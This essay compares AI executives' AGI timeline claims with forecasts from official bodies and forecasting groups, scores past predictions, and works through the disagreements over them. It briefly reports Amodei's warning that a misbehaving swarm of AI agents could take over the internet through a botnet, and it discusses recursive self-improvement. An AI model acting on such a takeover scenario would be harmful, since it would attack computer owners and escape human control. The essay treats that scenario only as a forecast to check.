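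RAND also runs exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), in which participants face an acute AI crisis and work out what it means, while someone playing the National Security Advisor guides the discussion. The scenario begins in the crisis, so participants don't have to predict when it will come. Outside the exercise, officials still need at least a rough date, because a country can train more engineers in ten years but not in ten months.

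Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning "already next year", when people had once expected it around 2050. A team from RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried to supply an independent assessment. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes her and then examines whether AGI could come soon, defining it as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work.

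They reviewed about 300 documents to check the claim. They compared AGI timelines from expert surveys, forecasting platforms and mathematical models, then looked for limits on computing power, data or better algorithms that would make continued progress implausible. They concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, "or potentially earlier".

This is a real test but a lenient one, because finding no obstacle shows only that nothing obvious rules AGI out, not that it will arrive. The phrase "potentially earlier" also means that their account can't contradict an executive who says 2028. The result counts against treating AGI as certain in 2026, but von der Leyen said only that AI was "approaching" human reasoning, which is loose enough to defend. She also spoke months before the test. Negele and colleagues want the Commission to order a full report on preparing for AGI, so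 that the analysis is done before the next such claim.

### "Normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think officials are asking about the wrong date, because AI could become extremely capable long before it changes most people's work. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first, and took decades to rebuild their factories to make good use of the new power.

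In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so recent progress doesn't refute their position that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

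This changes which numbers matter to a ministry. If AGI arrives in either 2028 or 2033, and hospitals then need 15 years to reorganise around it, the full effects will come in 2043 or 2048. The ministry would learn more by studying the reorganisation than by trying to settle the arrival date. If AI shortened the reorganisation to two years, the arrival date would again matter more.

That could happen, because AGI might do much of the reorganising itself, and new firms can start with AI workers and no old habits. Some harms also need very little adoption. One criminal group with a capable model doesn't have to wait for hospitals to change their procedures. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such harms don't depend on wide adoption, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

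Kapoor and colleagues disagree most sharply with the *AI 2027* team about AI research, where a single company can adopt the technology and organisational delays are probably shortest. Both groups published their latest views on 10 November 2026. Lifland and colleagues expected AI to surpass human researchers within about a year. Kapoor and colleagues described a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. They had asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

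Both findings can be true. A company could work 1.7 times as fast with agents that write code and run experiments while people decide what to investigate, even if the same agents write bad papers on their own. But a superhuman AI researcher would also have to decide what to investigate. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials regularly with better models. If reviewers are still rejecting the papers in late 2027, the November forecast will look wrong.

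### From executives' dates to an act of Congress

One claim can be traced most of the way from the companies into law. In autumn 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, and Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. That October, Matteo Wong reported on such predictions in *The Atlantic* under the headline "The AI Boom Has an Expiration Date".

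Mitre testified next, in March 2025, and cited Wong's article as his only source on the timing of AGI. He neither tested nor repeated the executives' dates. He still raised the possibility of AGI, but used the phrase "the next few years" only in a hypothetical question to the senators.

Mike Rounds, the Republican senator who chaired that hearing, introduced a bill four months later for an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon. The committee would study progress towards AGI, rival countries' efforts and military uses, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to congress.wiki (2025). The timing suggests that the testimony helped, but Rounds may have had the idea already, and other groups were also lobbying on AI.

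In December 2025 Congress included a version of the committee in section 1535 of the annual defence act. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) explains that senior defence officials must forecast how AI will develop and plan for systems such as AGI. They must also examine technologies that might lead to such systems, from today's leading models to brain-inspired computing (DefenseScoop, 2025).

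So the executives' dates were gone by the second step, and the last step required officials to make the estimate that the think tank had not made. Congress made this harder by leaving AGI undefined in the final act. An earlier version had described it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The committee will now have to choose a threshold before it can forecast anything. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the end of January 2027 as the deadline for the committee's report, which is the same as in Rounds's bill and later than Amodei's "as early as 2026."

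## How far the assessments differ from executives' dates

The Pentagon's committee needs to know the executives' dates to compare its forecast with them, and those dates keep changing. The table below shows one statement from 2024 or early 2025 and one from 2026 for each of four executives.

| Executive | Said in | Capability | Year | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 | "As early as"; could take much longer |
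| | June 2026 | Powerful AI | 2027–28 | Likely, if the scaling laws hold |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence | About 2030–32 | "Possible"; may take longer |
| | November 2026 | Superintelligence | None | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | AGI | 2030–35 | Would come gradually |
| | October 2026 | AGI | 2028–29 | None reported |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | Smarter than any one person | 2025 | "Probably" |
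| | January 2026 | Smarter than any one person | 2026–27 | "Might" by the end of 2026 |

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Altman's original phrase was "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from September 2024 is March 2030, and 3,000 days is December 2032.

Altman's latest statements are harder to use. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he signed with Greg Brockman on 30 November, describes superintelligence as still to come but gives no year. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), published two days later, reports his prediction that the company's next models will be more intelligent than anything else people have ever encountered. Taken literally, that would mean the next models will be superintelligent. He was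 probably just speaking enthusiastically, but an official can't tell which of the two statements to check.

Amodei made a more specific claim about danger in September, when he worried that a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, within 6 to 12 months. That period ends in September 2027. The testing institutes are the obvious bodies to check this claim, but AISI's simulated attacks were on small, undefended networks.

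### The assessments on the same test

The next table applies the four-part test of a checkable claim to the assessments.

| Assessment | Capability | Threshold | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, fastest scenario | Cognitive work | Matches or surpasses people | None | 2030 |
| GO-Science, Take-Off | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Outperforms experts | None | From 2029 |
| AISI | Most cognitive tasks | Matches or surpasses people | "Plausible" | "Coming years" |
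| METR's trend | Software tasks of a chosen length | Succeeds half the time | None | Depends on the doubling time |
| Metaculus, general AI (late 2025) | Exams, programming, conversation, building a model car | A set standard for each | 50% | June 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (spring 2026) | Every desk occupation | Beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of tasks | 40% (50% if AGI arrives by 2100) | 2050 |
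| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | All white-collar work | Able to automate it | 35–65% | Before 2028 |

The top four assessments give no usable probability, so they can contradict only an executive who claims certainty. The other three differ from each other about as much as they differ from the executives' dates. Amodei can therefore look reckless or ordinary, depending on which one an official uses to check his claims.

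### Matching experts by December 2028

Suppose an executive says in December 2026 that AI will likely match experts at nearly everything within two years. Amodei and Hassabis have both said something close to this.

The nearest OECD scenario is "progress accelerates", in which AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work by 2030. The late-2028 claim is consistent with this scenario, because AI that reached that level in 2028 would presumably still be there in 2030. GO-Science's nearest trajectory is the take-off, in which AI outperforms experts "from 2029 onwards". The claim is a month earlier than that, too small a gap to call a contradiction. The early end of Amodei's own range, mid-2027, is a year and a half earlier than GO-Science's fastest trajectory.

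If "nearly everything" includes software projects that take a person a working year, METR's trend implies that AI could do them in about May 2028 at the newest doubling time (3.6 months) or around the start of 2030 at the old one (seven months). So for software, the claim fits the trend at the recent pace but not at the old one. The trend does not cover management, negotiation or most other expert work.

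The Forecasting Research Institute's panel contradicts the claim that AGI is "likely" by 2028. Its experts gave AGI about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, so the chance by 2028 can't be higher than that. Spreading the 20 points evenly over the years would put about 4 before the end of 2028. Metaculus forecasters gave roughly a 25 per cent chance by October 2028, using a definition of AGI that includes assembling a model car, which also contradicts "likely".

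If the executive had said that AI *could* match experts within two years, every assessment in the table would allow for it, or at least not rule it out.

### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and added that the company might "totally fail". This was a goal rather than a prediction, but many readers probably took it as a forecast, so it is worth checking as one. One testable version is that by March 2028 AI will be able to carry out month-long research projects alone and match the quality of work done by OpenAI's own staff.

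The closest OECD scenario is "Progress continues", in which AI does professional computer tasks that would take a person a month, while people set the general direction. It describes 2030, so an automated researcher in March 2028 would be well ahead of it, although the OECD's fastest scenario allows for one. GO-Science's middle trajectory also allows for one without any take-off, because AI already outperforms people in certain domains, and AI research could be one of them. An automated researcher by March 2028 would contradict GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, in which skilled people are still better at coming up with original ideas in 2030.

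If the recent pace continues, METR's trend implies that AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks in 2027, well before the deadline. The trend covers only coding, and METR has just one round of results on whether AI can choose a good research question.

No pooled forecast directly covers an automated researcher. The closest is METR's pilot, in which forecasters with AI experience gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. OpenAI could build its automated researcher and still not triple the speed of progress if limited computing power held back the researcher's work. The pilot's results therefore don't contradict OpenAI's goal, though they give it little support.

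Lifland and colleagues, the outside group closest to the subject, now expect a *superhuman* AI researcher in 2027, which is a higher standard and an earlier date than OpenAI's.

### Dates, definitions and effects

Much of the 22-year gap between "2028" and "2050" comes from something other than disagreement about technology, though an official comparing the two dates may not realize this.

Forecasters disagree about dates even for the same milestone. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland gave dates for the automated coder that ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. The three work together and share a model, so forecasters who don't would probably differ by more than those 26 months. The pilot's two groups also disagreed on the same question, with answers of 20 and 8 per cent.

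People who agree about the technology can still give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. A month later, Hassabis said it was two to three years away. Google's best models were not two years behind OpenAI's, so nearly all of the difference must come from how the two men define the term.

It is also unclear what Hassabis means by AGI. The definition that Kanchwala reported sounds like GO-Science's middle level. According to a Chinese report of the same interview, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI is a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which is stricter. He has also proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hardly any human expert would pass that. If Hassabis holds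 AGI to this standard, his date is a much bolder claim than it first appears, and it is not clear that the panel's 2050 date refers to anything harder.

The remaining difference is that executives predict AI's effects on the world as well as its capabilities. In his September essay, Amodei says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. In June, Hassabis predicted a century's worth of change in a decade, with ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reports an even bigger claim, that AGI would let people start colonising the galaxy in 2030. None of the assessments in the table gives a date for anything like this.

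Amodei accepts that the physical world will slow AI down. *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Hassabis's own drug company, Isomorphic Labs, illustrates the delay. DeepMind spun it off in 2021 to make drugs with AI. In February 2026 the company reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's protein model, on the hardest cases of predicting how a protein binds to a small molecule. In May it raised $2.1 billion. Yet for 2026 it planned only to file its first application to test a drug in people, and clinical trials take years more.

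Kapoor and colleagues could therefore accept Amodei's forecast of powerful AI in 2028 and still expect few of the cures he predicts to arrive by 2036. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) likewise finds barriers to adoption in all its scenarios, including the take-off scenario. The executives also disagree with one another about AI's effects. Altman said in a July interview that people would be busier in a world with superintelligence, which is closer to GO-Science's Augmented Growth scenario than to the mass unemployment that other AI leaders have warned about.

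### How the gap has moved since 2024

Hassabis has shortened his timeline the most clearly. In March 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. By April 2026 he saw a very good chance of it within five years, and in June he said three to five, give or take a year, which put the middle of his range in mid-2030. By October the middle was spring 2029, 14 months earlier.

Several outside experts also shortened their timelines in the autumn. In December 2025, Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* team expected an automated coder in late 2029. The team now expects something more advanced in 2027. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the executives' hype. When he revisited the article, he concluded that his forecast had been too slow. His argument had relied on four sources of progress continuing until 2028: pretraining, reinforcement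 learning, giving models more time to think, and better software around them. All four have continued so far. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. That is the earliest date they considered possible, and the date they expect may be years later.

The large forecasting groups have not moved closer to executives' dates, at least in the figures available. Metaculus's date for general AI moved three years later during 2025, and in the spring of 2026 the panel's median years were 2047 and 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. The gap between executives and the best-known pooled forecasts has therefore grown since 2024, while their gap with outside AI specialists has nearly closed.

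The gap may have grown partly because the panel's forecasts are older than the claims they are compared with. Amodei says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026. The panel answered in April and May, so its members could not have taken this into account. When an official compares an October claim with a May forecast, part of the difference comes from five months of news. The panel should answer the same question again before anyone draws strong conclusions from the difference.

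Musk is the clearest case of an executive whose date has moved later. In March 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single person in 2025, and by January 2026 he had moved this to 2026 or 2027. Amodei's date also appears to have moved, from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, but the two aren't directly comparable because he gave 2026 as the earliest possible date ("as early as") and 2027 or 2028 as the "likely" one. Between those two statements, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power", without giving a date.

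The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to slow down deliberately by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and says the wait could grow. If Anthropic needs five more generations of models to reach powerful AI, five 14-day waits would add 70 days, which is very little compared with a gap of 20 years. The slowdown also isn't evidence that Amodei thinks the technology is harder to develop than he once did. He seems to think it is easier, which is why he wants to slow it down.

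### What the disagreement depends on

People who expect AGI by 2029 and people who expect it after 2045 have mostly seen the same test results. They disagree on three main points about what happens next.

One disagreement is whether AI's progress on verifiable tasks will carry over to work that needs judgment. Amodei already sees gains in law and finance similar to those in coding. Optimists can add that mathematicians need some sense of which approach is worth trying, and AI has proved famous open problems. Sceptics reply that the AI got feedback from a proof checker on whether it had succeeded, and that most work that needs judgment offers no such feedback to train on.

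METR's judgment tasks could help narrow this disagreement. In November 2026, METR's staff found none of the models' proposed tests of AI useful. If they adopt several for real use in 2027, sceptics should move their dates much earlier. If time horizons on software grow another tenfold and the proposals are still useless, optimists should move theirs later, because a year of extraordinary progress on software will have barely improved the models' judgment.

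The second disagreement is over whether AI research speeds itself up, and by how much. AI obviously helps its developers. But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so what matters is whether the help grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose that AI's ability takes four months to double, and that each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. If q is below 1:

time for all the doublings = first doubling time ÷ (1 − q)

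If q is 0.8, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 20 months. Nothing physical can double without limit, so AI would hit some other obstacle first, but by then it would be enormously more capable. If q is 1.2, fewer than four doublings fit into the same 20 months, or about a 14-fold gain, which is still fast.

The two cases look alike at the start. The second doubling takes 3.2 months in one and 4.8 in the other, a difference of about seven weeks, and measurements of AI are not nearly precise enough to detect that reliably. Well-informed people can therefore disagree about whether the same summer of progress shows that a runaway process has begun. A fast summer could also have a more ordinary explanation, such as OpenAI catching up after two years of trouble with pretraining.

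METR's estimate for Anthropic is the best evidence so far, but its range, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, is too wide to settle the matter. A second assessment with fewer redactions would help a lot. A figure above 3, with most of the speedup due to AI, should make anyone who expects AGI after 2045 less confident in that forecast. If the figure is no higher than 1.5 even with much better models, Amodei's explanation for the faster progress is probably wrong.

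The third is whether developers will run short of computing power, data or energy. In April, Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck. Altman named chips first and electricity second, and admitted that he had badly underestimated how much computing AI would need. Bengio and colleagues, however, found no hard limit that would stop the growth in training compute before about 2030.

I don't think these statements conflict.

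A limit on computing growth that arrives around 2030 would not prevent AGI in 2028. It matters much more for later forecasts, because fivefold yearly growth in computing power would be very hard to sustain through the 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time growth slows, each further step will take longer than the last, and the wait could be long. A forecaster could sensibly give AGI a fair chance of arriving by 2030 and a much lower chance in each year after that.

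Running out of training data would hurt most in work that needs judgment, where progress is already slowest. This is because AI-written text makes up for a shortage best where a computer can check the answers.

Shortages of chips or power should be easy to see. If a leading developer postpones a large training run because of a shortage, rather than for safety reasons, the executives' dates should move later. If training compute is still growing fivefold a year at the end of 2028, anyone who had expected a shortage by then should drop that reason for a late date. Investors could also stop funding larger runs before power runs short, since each may cost ten times more than the last.

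## How earlier assessments turned out

Whether officials should believe executives or assessors depends partly on who has been right before. Most predictions about AGI itself can't be judged yet, but enough smaller predictions about AI have been settled to compare track records.

### Official reports from 2016 to 2023

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, defined "General AI" as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". The covering letter called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years.

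Neither judgment has been proved wrong yet, because the 20 years run until October 2036. But the officials were more sceptical than half the AI researchers in a survey they cited, who thought General AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. On the scale American intelligence analysts use, "very unlikely" means at most 20 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a 50 per cent chance only four years later.

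The reasons given in earlier assessments have held up less well than the dates they predicted. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that attempts to reach General AI by expanding narrow systems had "made little headway", since each application seemed to need its own methods. Language models now translate, write programs and prove theorems using one basic method.

The officials had also asked researchers how a government would notice General AI approaching. Some suggested watching for a robot that could do all the routine housecleaning a person does, and no such robot is on sale. Others suggested a single method that replaced several specialised ones. Others named particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, where a model trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. Language models have met the last two signs. Officials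 who watched for the signs on this list and disregarded the predicted date would have had a useful warning several years ago.

Two years later, *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, was more dismissive. It found "little to no progress in the development of artificial general intelligence", citing written evidence from one computer scientist. That fairly described what anyone could demonstrate in April 2018, but it was a poor guide to later progress. Google researchers had published the transformer design in June 2017, the same month the Lords appointed the committee, and hardly anyone yet knew what it would lead to.

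The committee also thought many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and mentioned superintelligent machines and a world without work. Neither has arrived, so the committee is still literally right. Its advice to look beyond deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) has held up less well, because nearly all the progress since then has come from deep learning. Funding a range of research may still have been sensible insurance.

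The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, reported in 2021. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Context* described AI as "a constellation of technologies". That description suited a defence department buying image recognition from one firm and logistics software from another. It fits less well when one model can do both jobs, although that model still depends on chips, data and other software. Later events can't refute the description because it isn't a prediction about AGI.

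The Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios came closest to events, perhaps because there were five of them. In one, a service is "badged as AGI" by 2030. OpenAI's president called his company's technology AGI in September 2026, though whether the evidence supports this is still disputed. Progress has already outpaced the slowest scenario. It is too early to judge the survey dates that the British government cited in 2023, which were all 2040 or later.

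The official judgments that have proved wrong are mostly about what existing methods couldn't do. It is too early to check the judgments about when AGI will arrive.

### Forecasts that lasted a few months

The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* included expert forecasts for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. The median forecast was that AI would solve 55 per cent of the problems by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030. According to Todd, AI had solved 94 per cent by September 2026, exceeding the 2030 forecast seven months after the report was published.

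This comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same problems, because FrontierMath's fourth tier is much harder than the first three. They probably do. Todd compares the 94 per cent with his own answer to a question from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which also supplied the experts' forecasts. The 40 per cent he gives for the end of 2025 also matches the best score at that time on the first three tiers, when models did far worse on the fourth.

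Bengio and colleagues also projected that AI would do software tasks lasting hours by 2027. METR estimated that the best model of February 2026 could already do tasks of about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. Even at 80 per cent, the best model in April could do three-hour tasks.

The 12-hour figure is uncertain, but not by enough to make the projection accurate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts this model's horizon by 40 per cent, to about seven hours. Errors in the human completion times may also have inflated the leading models' horizons. One method gives a correction of about 30 per cent, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60 per cent. Cutting the 12-hour figure by 60 per cent would still leave nearly five hours.

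Events contradicted part of the Government Office for Science's June 2026 scenarios even sooner. In the slow trajectory, AI in 2030 is still weak at novel insight. Three months after publication, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. By then the weakness had gone in mathematics, but it may well last in other fields, since models still did badly on METR's judgment tasks in November. A department can still plan with the slow scenarios, but it should assume that AI in 2030 is good at original work wherever a computer can check the result.

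### The forecasters' scores

The Forecasting Research Institute has the most careful record, because it asked its questions in 2022 and scored the answers later. Its tournament included 169 experts and superforecasters. When it scored the answers, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four on AI tests. The percentages below are the chances each group gave to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
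|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four, and the superforecasters' were further off. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Pooling the forecasts made them considerably more accurate, but still not clearly better than the program. This counts in favour of METR's and Epoch AI's approach, at least over two or three years.

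Todd looked at a later period, the 18 months to October 2026, and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd also includes the forecasts he got wrong himself.

| Question | Whose forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
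| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

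The last row is the most striking. In a December 2024 survey, researchers who had published at the leading conferences expected to wait about 30 years for the result, but it came in 21 months. Todd himself had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Schmidt, the former chair of the national security commission, was one of the few who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus responded by calling his forecast "pure fantasy".

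The ranking is less certain at the top than at the bottom. The forecasters answered numbered questions with dates, while executives made remarks in interviews and essays that someone had to interpret afterwards. Todd has argued since at least March 2025 that AGI may well come by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge, although the outcomes in the table don't depend on his opinions.

Cotra's forecast went out of date fastest. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a 50 per cent time horizon of about five hours, she forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a range of about 15 to 40 hours, with a one-in-five chance that the result would be lower and a one-in-five chance that it would be higher. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case the recent pace continued. Seven weeks later, after the 12-hour estimate, she called her forecast much too conservative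 and guessed over 100 hours.

By September, METR's estimate of the best model's horizon was about 40 hours, the top of her January range, with more than three months left in the year. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach roughly 80 hours at the end of December. Her January forecast would then be too low by a factor of more than three, and her correction would be slightly too high. METR's intervals are wide, though, so the correction may still prove accurate.

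### What the executives got wrong

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by mid-August 2026. Only one came true, the prediction of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code in 2025 failed, as did Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth failed prediction was from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who thought in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

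The success rate of 20 per cent is based on only five predictions, and the site deliberately picks the "loudest" ones. It also gives the same verdict to a date missed by a year as to one missed by decades. Musk had said "probably" and Altman had written that agents "may" join the workforce, so strictly speaking neither was refuted. Few readers would have understood the statements as that tentative, which is a good reason for executives to give numerical probabilities.

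According to Todd, a forecaster would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever company leaders expected within six months would take between six and 18 months. Leaders can therefore miss most of their deadlines and still be closer to the truth than people who expected the same developments to take ten years. An official who needs a date for a contract will care that a deadline was missed, but one deciding whether to train 5,000 accountants will care more about how far off it was.

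AI's economic effects have lagged behind its technical progress. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. The cautious forecasters were therefore right on the question most finance ministries ask. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario set in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75 per cent, which by the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to December 2028. They had warned in February that computing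 power and staff would probably grow more slowly from then on, which would push the dates back, leaving aside any speedup from AI itself.

Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* were too slow. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, then placed this several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) Whether the scenario looks too fast or too slow therefore depends on the measure and the date of the comparison.

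### A cautious bias or one fast period?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress since 2022. If this is because they are habitually cautious, their AGI dates are probably too late as well, but if progress was unusually fast in those years, we can infer much less about 2040 from their errors.

The four misses in the 2022 tournament are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because they were closely related. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised the scores on all four tests, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the results had been unrelated, their combined chance under the superforecasters' probabilities would have been about 1 in 32,000 (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023).

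The same people were also too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected cheaper green hydrogen than anyone managed to make. People who generally doubted new technology wouldn't have made these mistakes.

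Older AI forecasts show the same pattern. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. The National Science and Technology Council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI no more than 20 years away. In 1973 the British mathematician Sir James Lighthill doubted that anyone would achieve general-purpose AI in the twentieth century, and he was right. Anyone who checked this record in 1995 would have concluded that AI forecasters were far too optimistic and that official sceptics deserved more trust.

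Forecasters kept making the same error after they had noticed it, which makes it hard to blame on one fast period. The olympiad result came in July 2025, yet the panel still expected slow progress on FrontierMath that autumn. Cotra put "(again)" in the title of her correction. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (November 2026) wrote that AI was much better at AI research than he had realised and was also improving faster.

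Todd explains how even people who aren't inclined to caution can underestimate AI progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a reasonable hedge, but the forecasts will be too low for as long as the faster trend continues.

He also expected test scores to rise by a constant amount, when they were closer to rising by a constant multiple. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as big a step as one from 10 to 20, but he had tended to expect a score of 10 to rise to 12. Anyone who makes that mistake will underestimate progress by more each year.

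Most of the evidence therefore fits slow updating better than a general bias towards caution. Researchers can tell the two apart if progress slows. Forecasters who lag behind the trend will then overshoot because they will still expect the pace of 2026, while those with a cautious bias will still forecast too little progress. Todd corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and finds that his forecasts have been more accurate since, which suggests the problem can be fixed.

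### What this implies for forecasts of AGI

It is tempting to correct the AGI forecasts by the size of past errors. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median year of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. That was about 24 years away. The correction depends entirely on which past error an official chooses:

corrected wait = forecast wait ÷ (expected wait for the earlier event ÷ actual wait)

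| Earlier forecast | Error | Corrected AGI date |
|---|---|---|
| Famous mathematics problem | 30 years expected, 21 months needed (17-fold) | Late 2027 |
| FrontierMath at 75% | About five years expected, about one needed (5-fold) | 2031 |
| Large effects on GDP and jobs | None expected by now, none seen | 2050 |

These dates span nearly the whole range of opinion about AGI, and past errors suggest a direction but can't settle the matter alone. The least accurate forecasts were about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, while those about the wider economy held up. The institute's definition of AGI covers every desk occupation, including many in which nobody can quickly check the work. If progress on checkable tasks carries over well to those occupations, the large errors in the mathematics and programming forecasts are the relevant ones for judging AGI dates.

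Readers could instead adjust the executives' timelines using Todd's rule. If an executive said "two years" in December 2026, the adjusted date would fall between December 2028 and December 2032. But the rule comes from predictions about the next six months, and a claim about AGI could easily slip by a larger factor, as Simon's did.

Officials also cannot simply adopt the AGI dates of the forecasters who did best on recent questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risks, such as human extinction from AI, and found correlations close to zero. The comparison covered risks, not AGI dates, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasters who predicted test results well can also predict the 2030s.

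Davidson adjusted his forecasts only as far as he thought METR's surprising findings supported. He greatly changed his estimate of how soon AI will fully automate AI research, because the findings bear directly on it. He only moderately changed his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep speeding up. He argues that a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views of how much computing power limits progress, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

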